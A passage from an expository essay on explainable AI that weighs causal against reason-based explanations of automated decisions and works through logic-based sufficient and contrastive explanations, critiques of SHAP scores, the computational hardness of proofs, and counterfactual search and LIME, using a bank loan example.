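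Explanations of this kind can expose a bad decision. In a well-known test, LIME showed that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. Zerilli restates this as an argument: snow indicates a wolf, this picture contains snow, so it shows a wolf. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can reject the first premise without learning anything about the network's neurons.

He also argues that fairness requires similar standards for people and machines. Courts accept a judge's stated reasons even though nobody can follow the workings of the judge's brain, so it would be odd to demand much more from a machine in a similar role. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* disputes the comparison because giving reasons affects what people do next. A loan officer who tells an applicant that the bank requires an income of £40,000 will feel some pressure to approve the next person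 who earns it. A LIME report on a network's decision does not influence the network's later decisions in this way.

A bigger problem is that tracking a system's behaviour is a weaker standard than faithfulness. Zerilli considers a risk model that uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, but doesn't use race itself. An explanation that cited race might predict the model's scores well. He accepts that this explanation would be somewhat misleading but thinks it would still be valuable, since it would pick up a real pattern in the scores. It would help someone investigating whether the model treats groups differently. But a prisoner who took it to mean that the model had considered their race would be mistaken about their own case.

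He allows that some decisions need deeper explanations. For instance, a medical system might learn that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. The likely reason is that hospitals treat them more aggressively, but a doctor who knew only what the system had learned might conclude that asthma protects people. To avoid that mistake, the doctor would need to know more about how hospitals treat these patients, not about the network. Martens and colleagues warn more generally that AI models often rely on accurate proxies and don't need to represent the real causes of what they predict.

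How well the explainer has to reason depends on how rational the target system is. To use the intentional stance on a chess computer, someone has to be good enough at chess to rank moves, and that skill is useful because the computer plays well. But assuming that the wolf network knew what wolves look like would have led to the wrong explanation. LIME's fixed procedure found the influence of the snow, and a person described the result as a belief. In cases like this, the intentional stance supplies the wording of the explanation, but the evidence has to come from testing.

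### A manager who disagrees with the system

Baum and colleagues appeal to moral responsibility to argue that AI systems should give reason explanations. If an automated hiring system discriminates in a way that nobody could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame. A company can try to avoid this by having a person make the final decision. But people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Someone who turns on a light and, through a freak fault, electrocutes a neighbour is not to blame. Similarly, a manager who rejects an applicant on a system's advice may have no way of knowing that the advice was discriminatory.

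In their main example, a human resources manager, Herbert, is choosing candidates for an important job. After reading the applications, he puts April, a Black woman, in his top three. An AI system ranks her in the top ten, but not the top three. Herbert has good reasons for his view, including her grades at Yale and her work experience, but they aren't conclusive. The system may be biased against Black women, or it may rank April lower because people with her combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert can't tell whether following the system would wrong April or ignoring it would harm the company, so his choice is arbitrary either way.

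Baum and colleagues answer the objection that such disagreements are rare by pointing out that the system is useful to Herbert only if it can sometimes change his mind. They concede that he could follow either his own judgment or the system's, whichever has the better record, but it is hard to tell which is better at picking managers, and sometimes the records are equally good.

Herbert needs to compare his reasons with the system's. He and the system might disagree about a fact, such as how much experience April has, or about what a fact is a reason for. Suppose that April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and that Herbert is unscrupulous. The system ignores her Yale degree because of the bribe, and also treats the bribe as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert agrees that the degree no longer counts, but he thinks the bribe counts in her favour, because her rich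 and well-connected family could be useful to the company.

A contrastive explanation might tell Herbert that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed Yale. Baum and colleagues point out that this explanation doesn't show which role the bribe played. It may have cancelled a reason to hire April, been a separate reason not to hire her, or both.

More tests could often settle this. For example, someone could run the system on two applicants who didn't go to Yale and who differ only in whether a parent once paid a bribe. If the bribe lowers the rating, it counts against applicants in its own right. If it makes no difference, its only effect in April's case was probably to cancel the value of her degree. So the reason explanation contains more than a single contrastive explanation, but much of the extra information is still about what affects the output. An explainer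 has to reason to choose the right comparison and interpret the result.

Baum and colleagues can accept this because they define a system's reasons by their function. For them, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in producing a recommendation, and the system doesn't have to be aware of it. They also say that a system reasons, in a minimal sense, if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information. Even the bank's one-line lending rule meets this standard, which is much lower than requiring a system to search for an answer or test alternatives.

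The explainer has to do more if the target system has to do so little. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network might have no decision process in the relevant sense, or one that is hidden or too complex for people to understand. They suggest building a simpler model that people can describe in terms of reasons and that gives nearly the same recommendations for similar cases. The explainer then has to pick out the reasons that matter most to the audience and state how strong each one is. *Justifiability and AI* agrees that an effective explanation should provide motivating reasons, but it is much more critical of post hoc approximations, on the grounds that users can't tell from them what is happening inside the original model.

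### Why low income counts against an applicant

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that both Zerilli and Baum et al. are mistaken. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about reason explanations, and Graff thinks neither fits the methods for explaining AI.

On the first kind of theory, motivating reasons are states or dispositions that cause a decision. But the loan officer's tiredness also helped to cause the refusal, so being a cause isn't enough. The officer also has to take the low income to count in favour of refusing. Graff calls this a normative attitude and argues that it is unclear how a black-box model's internal states could amount to one. A high value somewhere in a network may push the output towards refusal, but the officer's tiredness influenced the decision in the same way without being a reason for it. Baum and colleagues'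 functional definition avoids this problem only by leaving out the normative attitude.

Better methods for looking inside networks might weaken this objection. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed describing AI systems by the propositions that make up their goals and models of the world, but he says researchers don't yet have broad and reliable techniques for finding these propositions. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) offers a first step by applying a formal theory of reasons to networks. But even if researchers found an internal feature that meant "low income" and made refusal more likely, they would still have to show that the network took low income to be a reason for refusal.

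According to the second kind of theory, a reason explanation interprets a decision by showing it in a positive light from the decider's perspective. This theory doesn't depend on internal states and is closer to Zerilli's approach. Graff objects that whoever gives such an explanation must be able to accurately answer normative why-questions about the decider, which are questions about why one thing counts in favour of another. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) uses the example of donating to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying. If someone asks why the deaths count in favour of donating, the answer has to appeal to something more basic, such as the badness of the consequences or respect for human dignity.

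The loan officer can also be asked why a low income counts in favour of refusing. She might be worried that the bank will lose its money, or that the applicant will end up with debts they can't manage. Both concerns make sense of the refusal, but they lead to different decisions if the applicant finds a guarantor. A guarantor protects the bank, so an officer who cares only about the bank's money should approve the loan, while one who is worried about the applicant might still refuse. A colleague who understood her reasons could predict whether she would approve the loan.

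The network that relied on snow seems to have counted it in favour of "wolf" only because the training pictures of wolves usually had snow in them. That explains what caused the network to rely on snow, and nothing suggests that the network had a view about why snow was relevant. An explainer who knew about animals could say that wolves live in cold places. A person could sensibly give that reason, but it would be a false account of how the network decided. Doran and colleagues' reasoning engine could make the same mistake if it knew more about lending than about the bank's system.

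Under the second kind of theory, then, an explainer has to infer what the decider cares about, work out how those concerns apply to the case, and distinguish them from the concerns a reasonable person would have in the same position. It also has to answer follow-up questions about cases that haven't arisen. LIME and SHAP only produce lists of influential features, which do none of this.

But a better explainer may not help, because the theory also assumes that the decider has concerns and beliefs that people can recognise. Graff argues that black-box models lack such concerns and beliefs. In a later work, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, Graff similarly argues that existing AI systems, and those likely in the foreseeable future, don't have moral reasons because they don't share the human "form of life", an idea from Wittgenstein. Graff recommends describing the output of explanation methods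 as causal, and warns that talk of reasons could lead users to expect too much of a system and rely on it too heavily.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) similarly worries that the explanations people want from automated systems may be difficult or impossible to get. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning technology, quotes a passage in which Taylor argues that asking for someone's reasons means treating them as a rational being, and compares asking a machine for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained. Downes replies that people don't really work that way either.

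Graff's objection is strongest for systems that can't answer questions, such as image classifiers and credit-scoring models. A language model can answer any number of why-questions, but its answers also have to be accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistaken account of its earnings prediction shows that a fluent answer can be false.

### Whether a system has anything to explain

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, defend the opposite view, that it can be appropriate to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. They probably then argue that a system that works well responds to facts that really do favour its recommendations, and does so in many different situations, so its success isn't luck. If a hiring system reliably finds good candidates, it seems natural to say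 that it recommends them for the qualities that make them good.

The snow network is a problem for this argument because it could look successful until somebody showed it a wolf on grass. Success is better evidence that a system responds to good reasons if it continues when misleading clues such as snow are removed. Even then, Graff could accept that the system responds reliably to the right facts but deny that it takes them to count in favour of anything, just as a thermostat responds reliably to temperature without treating it as a reason.

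Users still have a practical reason to want more than a list of causes. In Schmidt and Steffen (2025), Schmidt says that an autonomous system is trustworthy for a user only if it shares her goal and pursues it competently using the relevant information. She can't learn what goal the system is pursuing just from knowing that a higher income would have changed its decision.

Cappelen and Dever raise the more basic question of whether a system's states are about anything. They describe Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers and roughly 150,000 connections. She points to a neuron with the output 13,483 and asks what that means about her, and the bank can't tell her. Cappelen and Dever argue that there can't be reasons without content. Unless 550 means something like "Lucie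 is a high risk", there is no claim to justify. And unless SmartCredit also has states about, say, her income or late payments, nothing in it could justify that claim.

Cappelen and Dever think the content comes mainly from outside the network. SmartCredit's scores are about credit because its developers trained it to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases, and because banks use it for that purpose. Examining the neurons alone wouldn't show this. People have always explained their own and each other's decisions without knowing how the brain's neurons work, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that explaining a system's decisions doesn't require knowing its internal structure. They are tempted to add that such knowledge is irrelevant.

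That goes too far. SmartCredit's training history may show why 550 is about credit, but that history is the same for every applicant, so it can't show whether Lucie got a low score because of late card payments in her twenties or because she follows fans of French film on Twitter. Cappelen and Dever themselves say they haven't given Lucie a way to get a justification. To find out which details affected her score, someone would have to test the network on altered versions of her file or trace what happened inside the network.

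### Who has to reason

Explaining a decision by its reasons therefore demands more of the explainer than explaining it by its causes. The explainer first has to find out which considerations influenced the decision, because a consideration that didn't influence it can't have been the reason for it. The explainer then has to work out why those considerations mattered to the decider. A tested procedure can often do the first step, but no fixed procedure described here can do the second.

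Any system's behavior can be explained by its causes, as rain can, but it can be explained by the system's reasons only if the system has some. The disagreement is about what having reasons takes. Even the bank's lending rule could qualify by the standards of Zerilli and of Baum and colleagues. No black-box model has reasons by Graff's standard, so an explainer that reasoned well would decline to give any for it.

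Herbert may not need to settle this. If he knows which facts lowered April's ranking, how strongly, and whether they did so alone or by cancelling something else, he can judge for himself whether they are good reasons. Baum and colleagues accept that other kinds of explanation could make him responsible if he interprets them properly, although they expect this to take more work. Herbert would have to do that interpreting himself, but he is better placed to do it than a refused loan applicant usually is, because he knows about hiring and can question the result.

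The applicant may also be asking about the bank's reasons. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) point out in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people want to know both how a decision came about and why it is right, and that they tend to see automated systems as puppets of the institutions that use them. Someone at the bank chose the £40,000 threshold and can say why, so the bank can explain both what caused the refusal and why it has the rule. With a trained network, the bank can explain why it chose the data and the goal. But if the network has learned to mark people down for following fans of French film, nobody at the bank decided that it should, and the bank may have no reason to give.

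## Logical proof as a test of whether an explanation is correct

Whether a refused applicant wants causes or reasons, someone must first find out which features the decision depended on. Logic-based explanation, a field that took its present form around 2018, aims to do this by proof. Researchers express the system as a mathematical function, define exactly what counts as an explanation, and have a program prove that a candidate meets the definition. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, argues that less rigorous methods create distrust when people use them for high-risk decisions.

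Testing explanations by logical proof provides the strongest technical case for the view that an explainer has to reason well. Supporters of this view have built AI systems small enough to check by hand, and for these systems a popular explanation method ranks a feature that made no difference to the decision as the most important.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Let f be the system, v the applicant's details, and x any details that an applicant could have. A set of features S is sufficient for the decision if

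for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v).

This means that everyone who matches the applicant on those features gets the same decision, whatever their other features are. The complete file is always sufficient, so the definition needs a second condition to be useful. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one feature is removed. Many papers call it an abductive explanation.

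A set of features C is contrastive if changing only those features could produce a different decision:

there is an x such that xᵢ = vᵢ for each feature i outside C, and f(x) ≠ f(v).

A contrastive explanation is a set like this, again with no feature to spare.

The bank in the earlier example approves a loan if the income is at least £40,000 and the debt is under £10,000, or if there is a guarantor. The applicant earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and has no guarantor. With three features, there are eight sets to check:

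| Features that stay the same | Is refusal certain? | A change that would lead to approval |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Add a guarantor |
| Income | No | Add a guarantor |
| Debt | No | Add a guarantor |
| Guarantor | No | Raise the income to £40,000 |
| Income and debt | No | Add a guarantor |
| Income and guarantor | Yes | None |
| Debt and guarantor | No | Raise the income to £40,000 |
| All three | Yes | None |

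Two of the sets guarantee refusal, but one of them, the complete file, includes debt, which isn't needed to guarantee it. The only sufficient reason is therefore the low income together with the lack of a guarantor. The contrastive explanations are income alone and guarantor alone, since changing either would be enough to reverse the refusal. Debt appears in neither kind of explanation, so it is irrelevant to this decision.

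The sufficient reason fixes the income at exactly £30,000. Marques-Silva describes "inflated" explanations, which widen each value as far as possible while keeping the guarantee. In this case the result would be "any income below £40,000, and no guarantor". An applicant would find that more useful because it includes the threshold.

A program that has all the explanations of one kind can work out the other kind without consulting the system again. If a set of features includes nothing from one of the contrastive explanations, all the features in that explanation are free to change. Changing them could reverse the decision, so the set isn't sufficient. A sufficient set must therefore include at least one feature from every contrastive explanation. Any set that does so is also sufficient, because the remaining features don't contain a complete contrastive explanation.

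The sufficient reasons are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. A minimal hitting set contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The contrastive explanations are likewise the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, trace this result to work on diagnosing faults in the 1980s.

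For the applicant above, taking something from both {income} and {guarantor} can only give {income, guarantor}. A second applicant has the same income and no guarantor but owes £12,000. Adding a guarantor would still be enough. Without one, this applicant would have to both raise their income and reduce their debt. The contrastive explanations are therefore {guarantor} and {income, debt}, so the sufficient reasons are {guarantor, income} and {guarantor, debt}.

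The bank could correctly tell the second applicant that their debt is over the limit and they have no guarantor, since that is a sufficient reason. But if they paid off £5,000 and reapplied, the bank would refuse them again because of their income. The family that was refused public housing twice had the same problem. The language model gave them a valid sufficient reason, the assets, but the family needed the contrastive explanation, which contains both the assets and the home.

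### How a solver finds a sufficient reason

Checking every set soon becomes impractical, since 30 features have more than a billion of them. The usual method starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time. For the first applicant, it goes as follows:

1. Let the income vary, and keep the debt at £5,000 with no guarantor. An income of £40,000 would lead to approval, so the income has to stay in the explanation.
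2. Let the debt vary, and keep the income at £30,000 with no guarantor. No level of debt would lead to approval, so the program drops the debt.
3. Let the guarantor vary as well as the debt, and keep only the income. Adding a guarantor would lead to approval, so the guarantor has to stay.

This leaves income and guarantor. The program doesn't need to recheck income, because dropping other features can only make an approval easier to reach.

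The solver does the difficult part of each step. The program gives it a formula stating that the decision follows the bank's rule, that the features still in place have the applicant's values, and that the decision is approval. The solver either finds values that make the formula true, which are a counterexample, or proves that there are none. In step 2, the condition for approval becomes

(30,000 ≥ 40,000 and debt < 10,000) or false.

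The first comparison is false whatever the debt is, so the whole formula is false too, and the solver shows this without trying any particular debt.

The program can't save time by testing each feature separately and dropping all those that pass. For the second applicant, refusal is certain if only the income or only the debt varies, but not if both do. An explainer that changed one feature at a time would wrongly treat both as irrelevant. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for explaining neural networks, describes the general problem that two features can each be irrelevant alone but critical together.

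The order in which the program drops features can affect the explanation. Suppose an applicant has an income of £50,000, a debt of £5,000 and a guarantor. If the program drops the income first, it ends up with only the guarantor, but if it drops the guarantor first, it ends up with income and debt. No feature can be removed from either explanation, yet one is shorter. Finding the shortest possible explanation can be much harder than finding one from which no feature can be removed.

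Even this simple procedure can improve on a printed rule. Suppose the bank stores its rule as a decision tree that checks the debt, then the income, then the guarantor. The printed path for the first applicant would be "debt under £10,000, income under £40,000, no guarantor: refuse". This records the steps accurately but includes a condition that made no difference to the outcome. Marques-Silva reports that paths through decision trees can contain any number of redundant conditions. A person or program has to infer which conditions to remove, even though the system recorded everything it did.

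### What SHAP scores measure

Researchers in this field also use their definitions to judge other methods, and SHAP has received the most criticism. SHAP gives every feature a score instead of selecting a set of them. It is based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s as a way to divide what a group achieves among its members. If the members join in a random order, each one's share is the average amount by which the group's value changes when they join:

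φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of features, the sum covers every set S that doesn't include feature i, and v(S) is the value of S. The fraction is the probability that S contains exactly the features that joined before i. With three features, it is 1/3 if S is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 if S contains one of them.

SHAP defines v(S) as the system's average output over all inputs that match the applicant on the features in S. To apply this to the loan, count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Suppose that half of all applicants have a high enough income, half have a low enough debt and half have a guarantor, and that these are independent of each other. The average output is then 5/8. The first applicant's output is 0, and SHAP divides the difference of −5/8 among the features:

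- guarantor: −10/24, or about −0.42
- income: −7/24, or about −0.29
- debt: +2/24, or about +0.08

The ranking is sensible, but debt gets a score even though no level of debt would have changed this decision. The score comes from averaging over other possible applicants. If nobody knew the applicant's income or whether they had a guarantor, learning that their debt was low would make approval seem more likely.

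Létoffé and colleagues give an example, a decision tree with three features, in which the ranking is also wrong. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, and feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are 12 possible inputs. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. When feature 1 is 0, four of the six inputs give 0. In the other two, feature 3 is 0 or 1, and the output is 4 if feature 2 is 0 and 7 if feature 2 is 1.

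The task is to explain why the input (1, 1, 2) has the output 1. Keeping feature 1 the same guarantees this output whatever happens to the others, and changing the others alone can't alter it. Feature 1 is therefore the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive explanation. But SHAP works from these averages:

| Features that stay the same | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 17/12 |
| Feature 2 | 5/3 |
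| Feature 3 | 1/2 |
| Features 2 and 3 | 1/2 |
| Any set that includes feature 1 | 1 |

For feature 1, the formula gives

φ₁ = (1/3)(1 − 17/12) + (1/6)(1 − 5/3) + (1/6)(1 − 1/2) + (1/3)(1 − 1/2)
= −5/36 − 4/36 + 3/36 + 6/36 = 0.

For the other two, leaving out the terms that equal zero, it gives

φ₂ = (1/3)(5/3 − 17/12) = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

φ₃ = (1/3)(1/2 − 17/12) + (1/6)(1/2 − 5/3) = −11/36 − 7/36 = −0.5.

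The only feature that matters gets a score of 0, while an irrelevant one gets the largest score. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) point out in *The Explanation Game* that a score of 0 is supposed to mean that a feature contributed nothing. Anyone who read the scores this way would be wrong about which features matter in the tree.

SHAP's scores can still be defended as correct answers to a different question, which is how much each feature's value moves the expected output away from the average. They add up to −5/12, the difference between this output, 1, and the average output, 17/12. Learning that feature 3 is 2 rules out the outputs 4 and 7, so it lowers the expected output a lot. Learning that feature 1 is 1 lowers the expected output if nothing else is known but raises it if feature 3 is already known, and these effects cancel out. The scores are true of the tree, but they don't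 help someone who wants to know what guaranteed the output or what could have changed it.

The zero also depends on the numbers used in the example. Létoffé and colleagues treat the tree as a classifier, so 0, 1, 4 and 7 are only labels for categories. If the labels 4 and 7 were changed to 2 and 3, the tree would sort every input exactly as before, but feature 1's score would rise to about 0.28, overtaking feature 3's at about −0.22. If the output were 1 for the category in question and 0 for any other, feature 1 would score 0.5 and the others 0. A careful user could therefore avoid the problem here, but it is still worrying that the names of the categories can affect the explanation.

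Changing the labels doesn't help when the outputs are real quantities. For this case, Létoffé and colleagues construct a two-feature model whose output varies continuously. For the input they explain, feature 1 alone fixes the output at 1, yet feature 1 receives a score of 0 and the other feature receives 0.5.

Their solution keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the averages with a v(S) that is 1 if the set S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Feature 1 of the tree then scores 1 and the others score 0. For the first loan applicant, income and guarantor score 1/2 each and debt scores 0. For the second, the guarantor scores 2/3, because it belongs to both sufficient reasons, and income and debt score 1/6 each. A feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. The corrected scores lose some information because they are never negative, so they can't show that low debt counted in the first applicant's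 favour.

Létoffé and colleagues also compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a tool that estimates the corrected scores, on 11 data sets. They measured how well the two rankings of features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the top few features. The average agreement ranged from 0.84 on iris, a small data set about flowers, to 0 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation", which fairly describes the MNIST result but not the iris one. Low agreement shows that the choice of question matters in practice, but it doesn't show which question a user should ask.

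nuSHAP used only a sample of inputs to test whether sets of features were sufficient, so the corrected scores in this comparison came without a proof about the whole model. If a sample of loan applications included nobody with a guarantor, a low income alone would look sufficient for refusal.

### How hard it is to prove an explanation

How hard it is to prove an explanation depends on the system. For a decision tree, programs can find a sufficient reason in polynomial time, which means the time needed grows manageably as the tree gets larger. For many other systems, no such method is known. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) compares neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees, with additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each feature. The last column applies when each feature has only a small, fixed set of possible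 values.

| Task | Neural networks and tree ensembles | Additive models |
|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | coNP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find the smallest contrastive explanation | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Polynomial time |
| Calculate exact SHAP scores for a numerical output | #P-complete | Polynomial time |
| Calculate exact SHAP scores for a yes-or-no output | #P-complete | #P-complete |

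"Smallest" means having the fewest features. Unless P = NP, no program can solve any of the problems in the middle column in polynomial time in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is especially hard because, under standard assumptions, a program might need exponentially many calls to a verifier (a solver for neural networks), and each call can be very slow. Exact SHAP scores are no easier to compute, so SHAP saves time over a proof only because the standard tool approximates them.

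These results describe the worst cases, and solvers often do much better in practice. Marques-Silva reports that solvers can efficiently explain random forests, a common type of tree ensemble, even though the problem is hard in theory. Medium and large neural networks, however, have been difficult for solvers since the field began.

A points example shows why additive models are easier to explain. Suppose an approved applicant is 7 points above the pass mark. The worst possible values would lower the score by 6 points for income, 4 for debt and 2 for time in their job. Debt and time in the job can lower it by only 6 points together, so the applicant's income guarantees approval by itself. To find the smallest explanation, a program sorts the features by how many points each could take off the score. It then lets them vary, starting with the smallest possible loss, and stops before the total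 exceeds the margin. If the one-at-a-time method had dropped income first, it would have had to keep both of the other features, giving a larger explanation.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models in which a small neural network calculates the points for each feature. A verifier first works out how far each feature could lower the total, one small network at a time. The number of further calls to the verifier grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

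The bank's rule isn't additive, because a high income helps only if the debt is low. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that interactions like this between features make finding the smallest sufficient reason as hard as it is for neural networks in general, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of features. The problem becomes manageable again if the interactions overlap very little.

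Another solution is to use a stricter test. Refaeli and colleagues illustrate it with a model made of two parts that share a feature. If the feature is 0, the parts contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the feature doesn't matter. But the stricter test adds the lowest value of each part, which gives −4, so the feature stays in the explanation. Explanations that pass the test are still guaranteed to be sufficient, but they may be longer than necessary.

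### Which networks researchers can explain

Provable methods have recently been extended to much larger neural networks, though a person could not always use the explanations they produce. The largest network in De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, has about 17 million adjustable numbers and 230,000 activations, the units whose switching on and off makes proofs difficult. The standard method took more than seven hours to explain how this network classified one photograph. Explanations for handwritten digits took about four hours and contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels.

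None of those 452 pixels was known to be necessary. The program kept them because the verifier reached its 60-second limit without finding a proof or a counterexample. De Palma and colleagues therefore propose separating the pixels for which the verifier finds a counterexample from those for which it runs out of time. On the same digits, this took 74 minutes and found about 207 pixels with counterexamples and 249 for which the verifier ran out of time. In one of their examples, the pixels with counterexamples suggest how the digit could turn into a different one, whereas the standard explanation covers too much of the image to mean anything.

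Boumazouza and colleagues save time by calculating cautious limits on how much a group of features could affect the output, which lets them drop many features at once. For one network that recognises traffic signs, this reduced the average time from 185 seconds to 7 and the average explanation from 338 features to 322. They also produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network. Their method never drops a feature that the guarantee needs, but it may keep irrelevant ones because its limits are cautious.

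*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose solver, guided by information about which neurons were active for the input being explained. The method explained networks of up to 14 layers with 50 neurons each, whereas its earlier version never finished on networks with more than four layers. Its explanations are formulas that can describe relationships between features, such as debt having to be less than a quarter of income, which a list of features can't express. But a formula can take up megabytes, and people need another program to turn it into something they can read or look at.

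All these networks are small by current standards. The 2020 language model that Browne and Swift mentioned was about a thousand times as large as the largest network De Palma and colleagues tested.

### What a proof takes for granted

Many of the proofs about images cover only small changes to the input. In the traffic-sign tests, for example, each value could change by only about 1% of its range. If a proof about the loan similarly covered only incomes within £1,000 of the applicant's £30,000, the lack of a guarantor would be a sufficient reason by itself, since no income in that range leads to approval. The proof would be valid, but the applicant wouldn't learn that an income of £40,000 would have been enough.

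Proofs that cover every conceivable input have the opposite problem, because some of those inputs could never occur. Suppose that the bank never accepts guarantors for people who earn less than £35,000. An income of £30,000 then guarantees refusal for any real applicant, but a solver that didn't know about the policy would also include the lack of a guarantor in its explanation. Marques-Silva describes research on working out such constraints and adding them to the proof. He also describes explanations that make the decision highly probable rather than certain, which can be short enough for people to understand when exact ones aren't.

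These choices limit what logic-based explanation can show about the need for reasoning. It does support the premise that finding out what a decision depended on takes inference, at least when people want a guarantee. A sufficient reason is a claim about every possible applicant who matches the file in certain ways. Testing some of them can refute the claim, but confirming it requires either testing all of them or proving that the rest would get the same decision. But an explanation can be correct without a guarantee. A method that only runs tests might be right nearly every time for the systems people use, and the constructed examples in which SHAP fails don't show how often such failures occur in those systems.

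The inference is also very narrow. The procedure that found the loan's sufficient reason takes only a few lines of code. It needs an exact description of the system and sound rules of inference, but no knowledge of banks, so the solver would have given the same answer if the features had been called A, B and C. Someone still has to decide which inputs to consider, whether the applicant needs a sufficient reason or a contrastive explanation, and which explanation to send if there are several.

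## Explanations made without a reasoning explainer

A logic solver draws inferences, though it has no background information about banks. Some other explainers draw no inferences and still explain decisions correctly, which is the main objection to the view that an explainer must reason well. If a printout, a search through a list or a fixed calculation consistently gives faithful explanations, people can rely on it whether or not it reasons.

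### A printed rule and a blind search

MYCIN's printed rules were faithful because the program had used them. A printed rule can also help people work out what would have happened in other cases. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) describes a clinic that scores patients with a simple sum, in which a raised level of troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, adds 1.0. Staff can see from the rule whether a different troponin result would have changed the decision, and they can challenge the rule if they disagree. The clinic later adds a chat assistant based on a language model. When someone asks it what would happen if only the troponin changed, it replies that the answer depends on the overall picture.

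The clinic is an illustration, not an experiment, and a capable model with the rule in its prompt would probably answer better. But Dana can get a definite answer from the sum and check it, without any reasoning by the explainer. Adding an assistant could even make the system harder to understand, if it gave vague answers about a clear rule.

When there is no rule to print, a program can look for a contrastive explanation by trial and error. It needs only a way to run the system and a measure of how far apart two applications are. The program lists altered versions of the applicant's file from nearest to farthest, submits them in that order and stops at the first approval. The search is blind because the results affect only when the program stops, not which version it tries next. The program therefore does not meet the definition of reasoning as a search in which every step depends on earlier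 results.

The applicant earns £30,000, owes £5,000 and has no guarantor. If adding a guarantor counts as one step, as does each £1,000 change in income or debt, the program finds almost at once that a guarantor would lead to approval. If adding a guarantor counts as 20 steps instead, because it is hard to find someone willing to take the risk, the program tries 164 files that the system refuses before it reaches those ten steps away. The system approves one of these, which has an income of £40,000. Both answers are correct, and each is certain to be the nearest change on the list that leads to approval, because the program has tried everything nearer.

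Language models have done poorly at this task, even when the decisions were their own. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to make predictions from small tables of data, then name changes that would have reversed them. The models tended to suggest changes so large that they were bound to work, like telling the loan applicant to earn £200,000. When they kept the changes small, the changes often failed to reverse the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models do better, so this weakness may be shrinking. A blind search avoids both problems if it can try enough versions.

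The main reason to prefer an explainer that reasons is that it can take less computing. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares post hoc methods with language models' explanations of their own decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. The post hoc methods gave substantially more reliable explanations but took much more computing. The paper also presents Ellmer, a tool that uses a model's self-explanation to choose where a post hoc method should start its search. This saved time while keeping the quality of the explanations. The self-explanation doesn't have to be right, because the procedure checks it.

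A blind search still depends on human choices. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that there is no principled way to choose the measure of distance, and the guarantor example shows how much that choice can matter. He also objects that these methods usually change one feature while holding the rest fixed, although features in the real world affect each other. Suppose the applicant borrows £6,000 for a training course and gets a job that pays £40,000. Their debt is now £11,000, which is over the limit, so the bank refuses them again. The explanation was true of the bank's system, but it was poor advice because the search did not account for how people come to earn more.

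### How LIME explains the refused loan

LIME tests a sample of altered inputs instead of a complete list, and summarises the results in a simple formula. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Represent the input by yes/no components that people can understand, such as whether a word appears in a text or whether a patch of an image is visible.
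2. Produce altered versions by switching components off at random, and run the system on each.
3. Calculate how close each altered version z is to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is the distance between them, and σ controls how quickly closeness falls as distance grows.
4. Find the weighted sum g, with no more than a chosen number of components, that makes Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² as small as possible.

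Here f(z) is the system's output. The last step fits the formula to the system's outputs, giving more weight to mistakes about close versions than distant ones. The weights in the formula are the explanation. None of the steps depends on what the system is for. In 2016, a laptop could explain a decision by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds.

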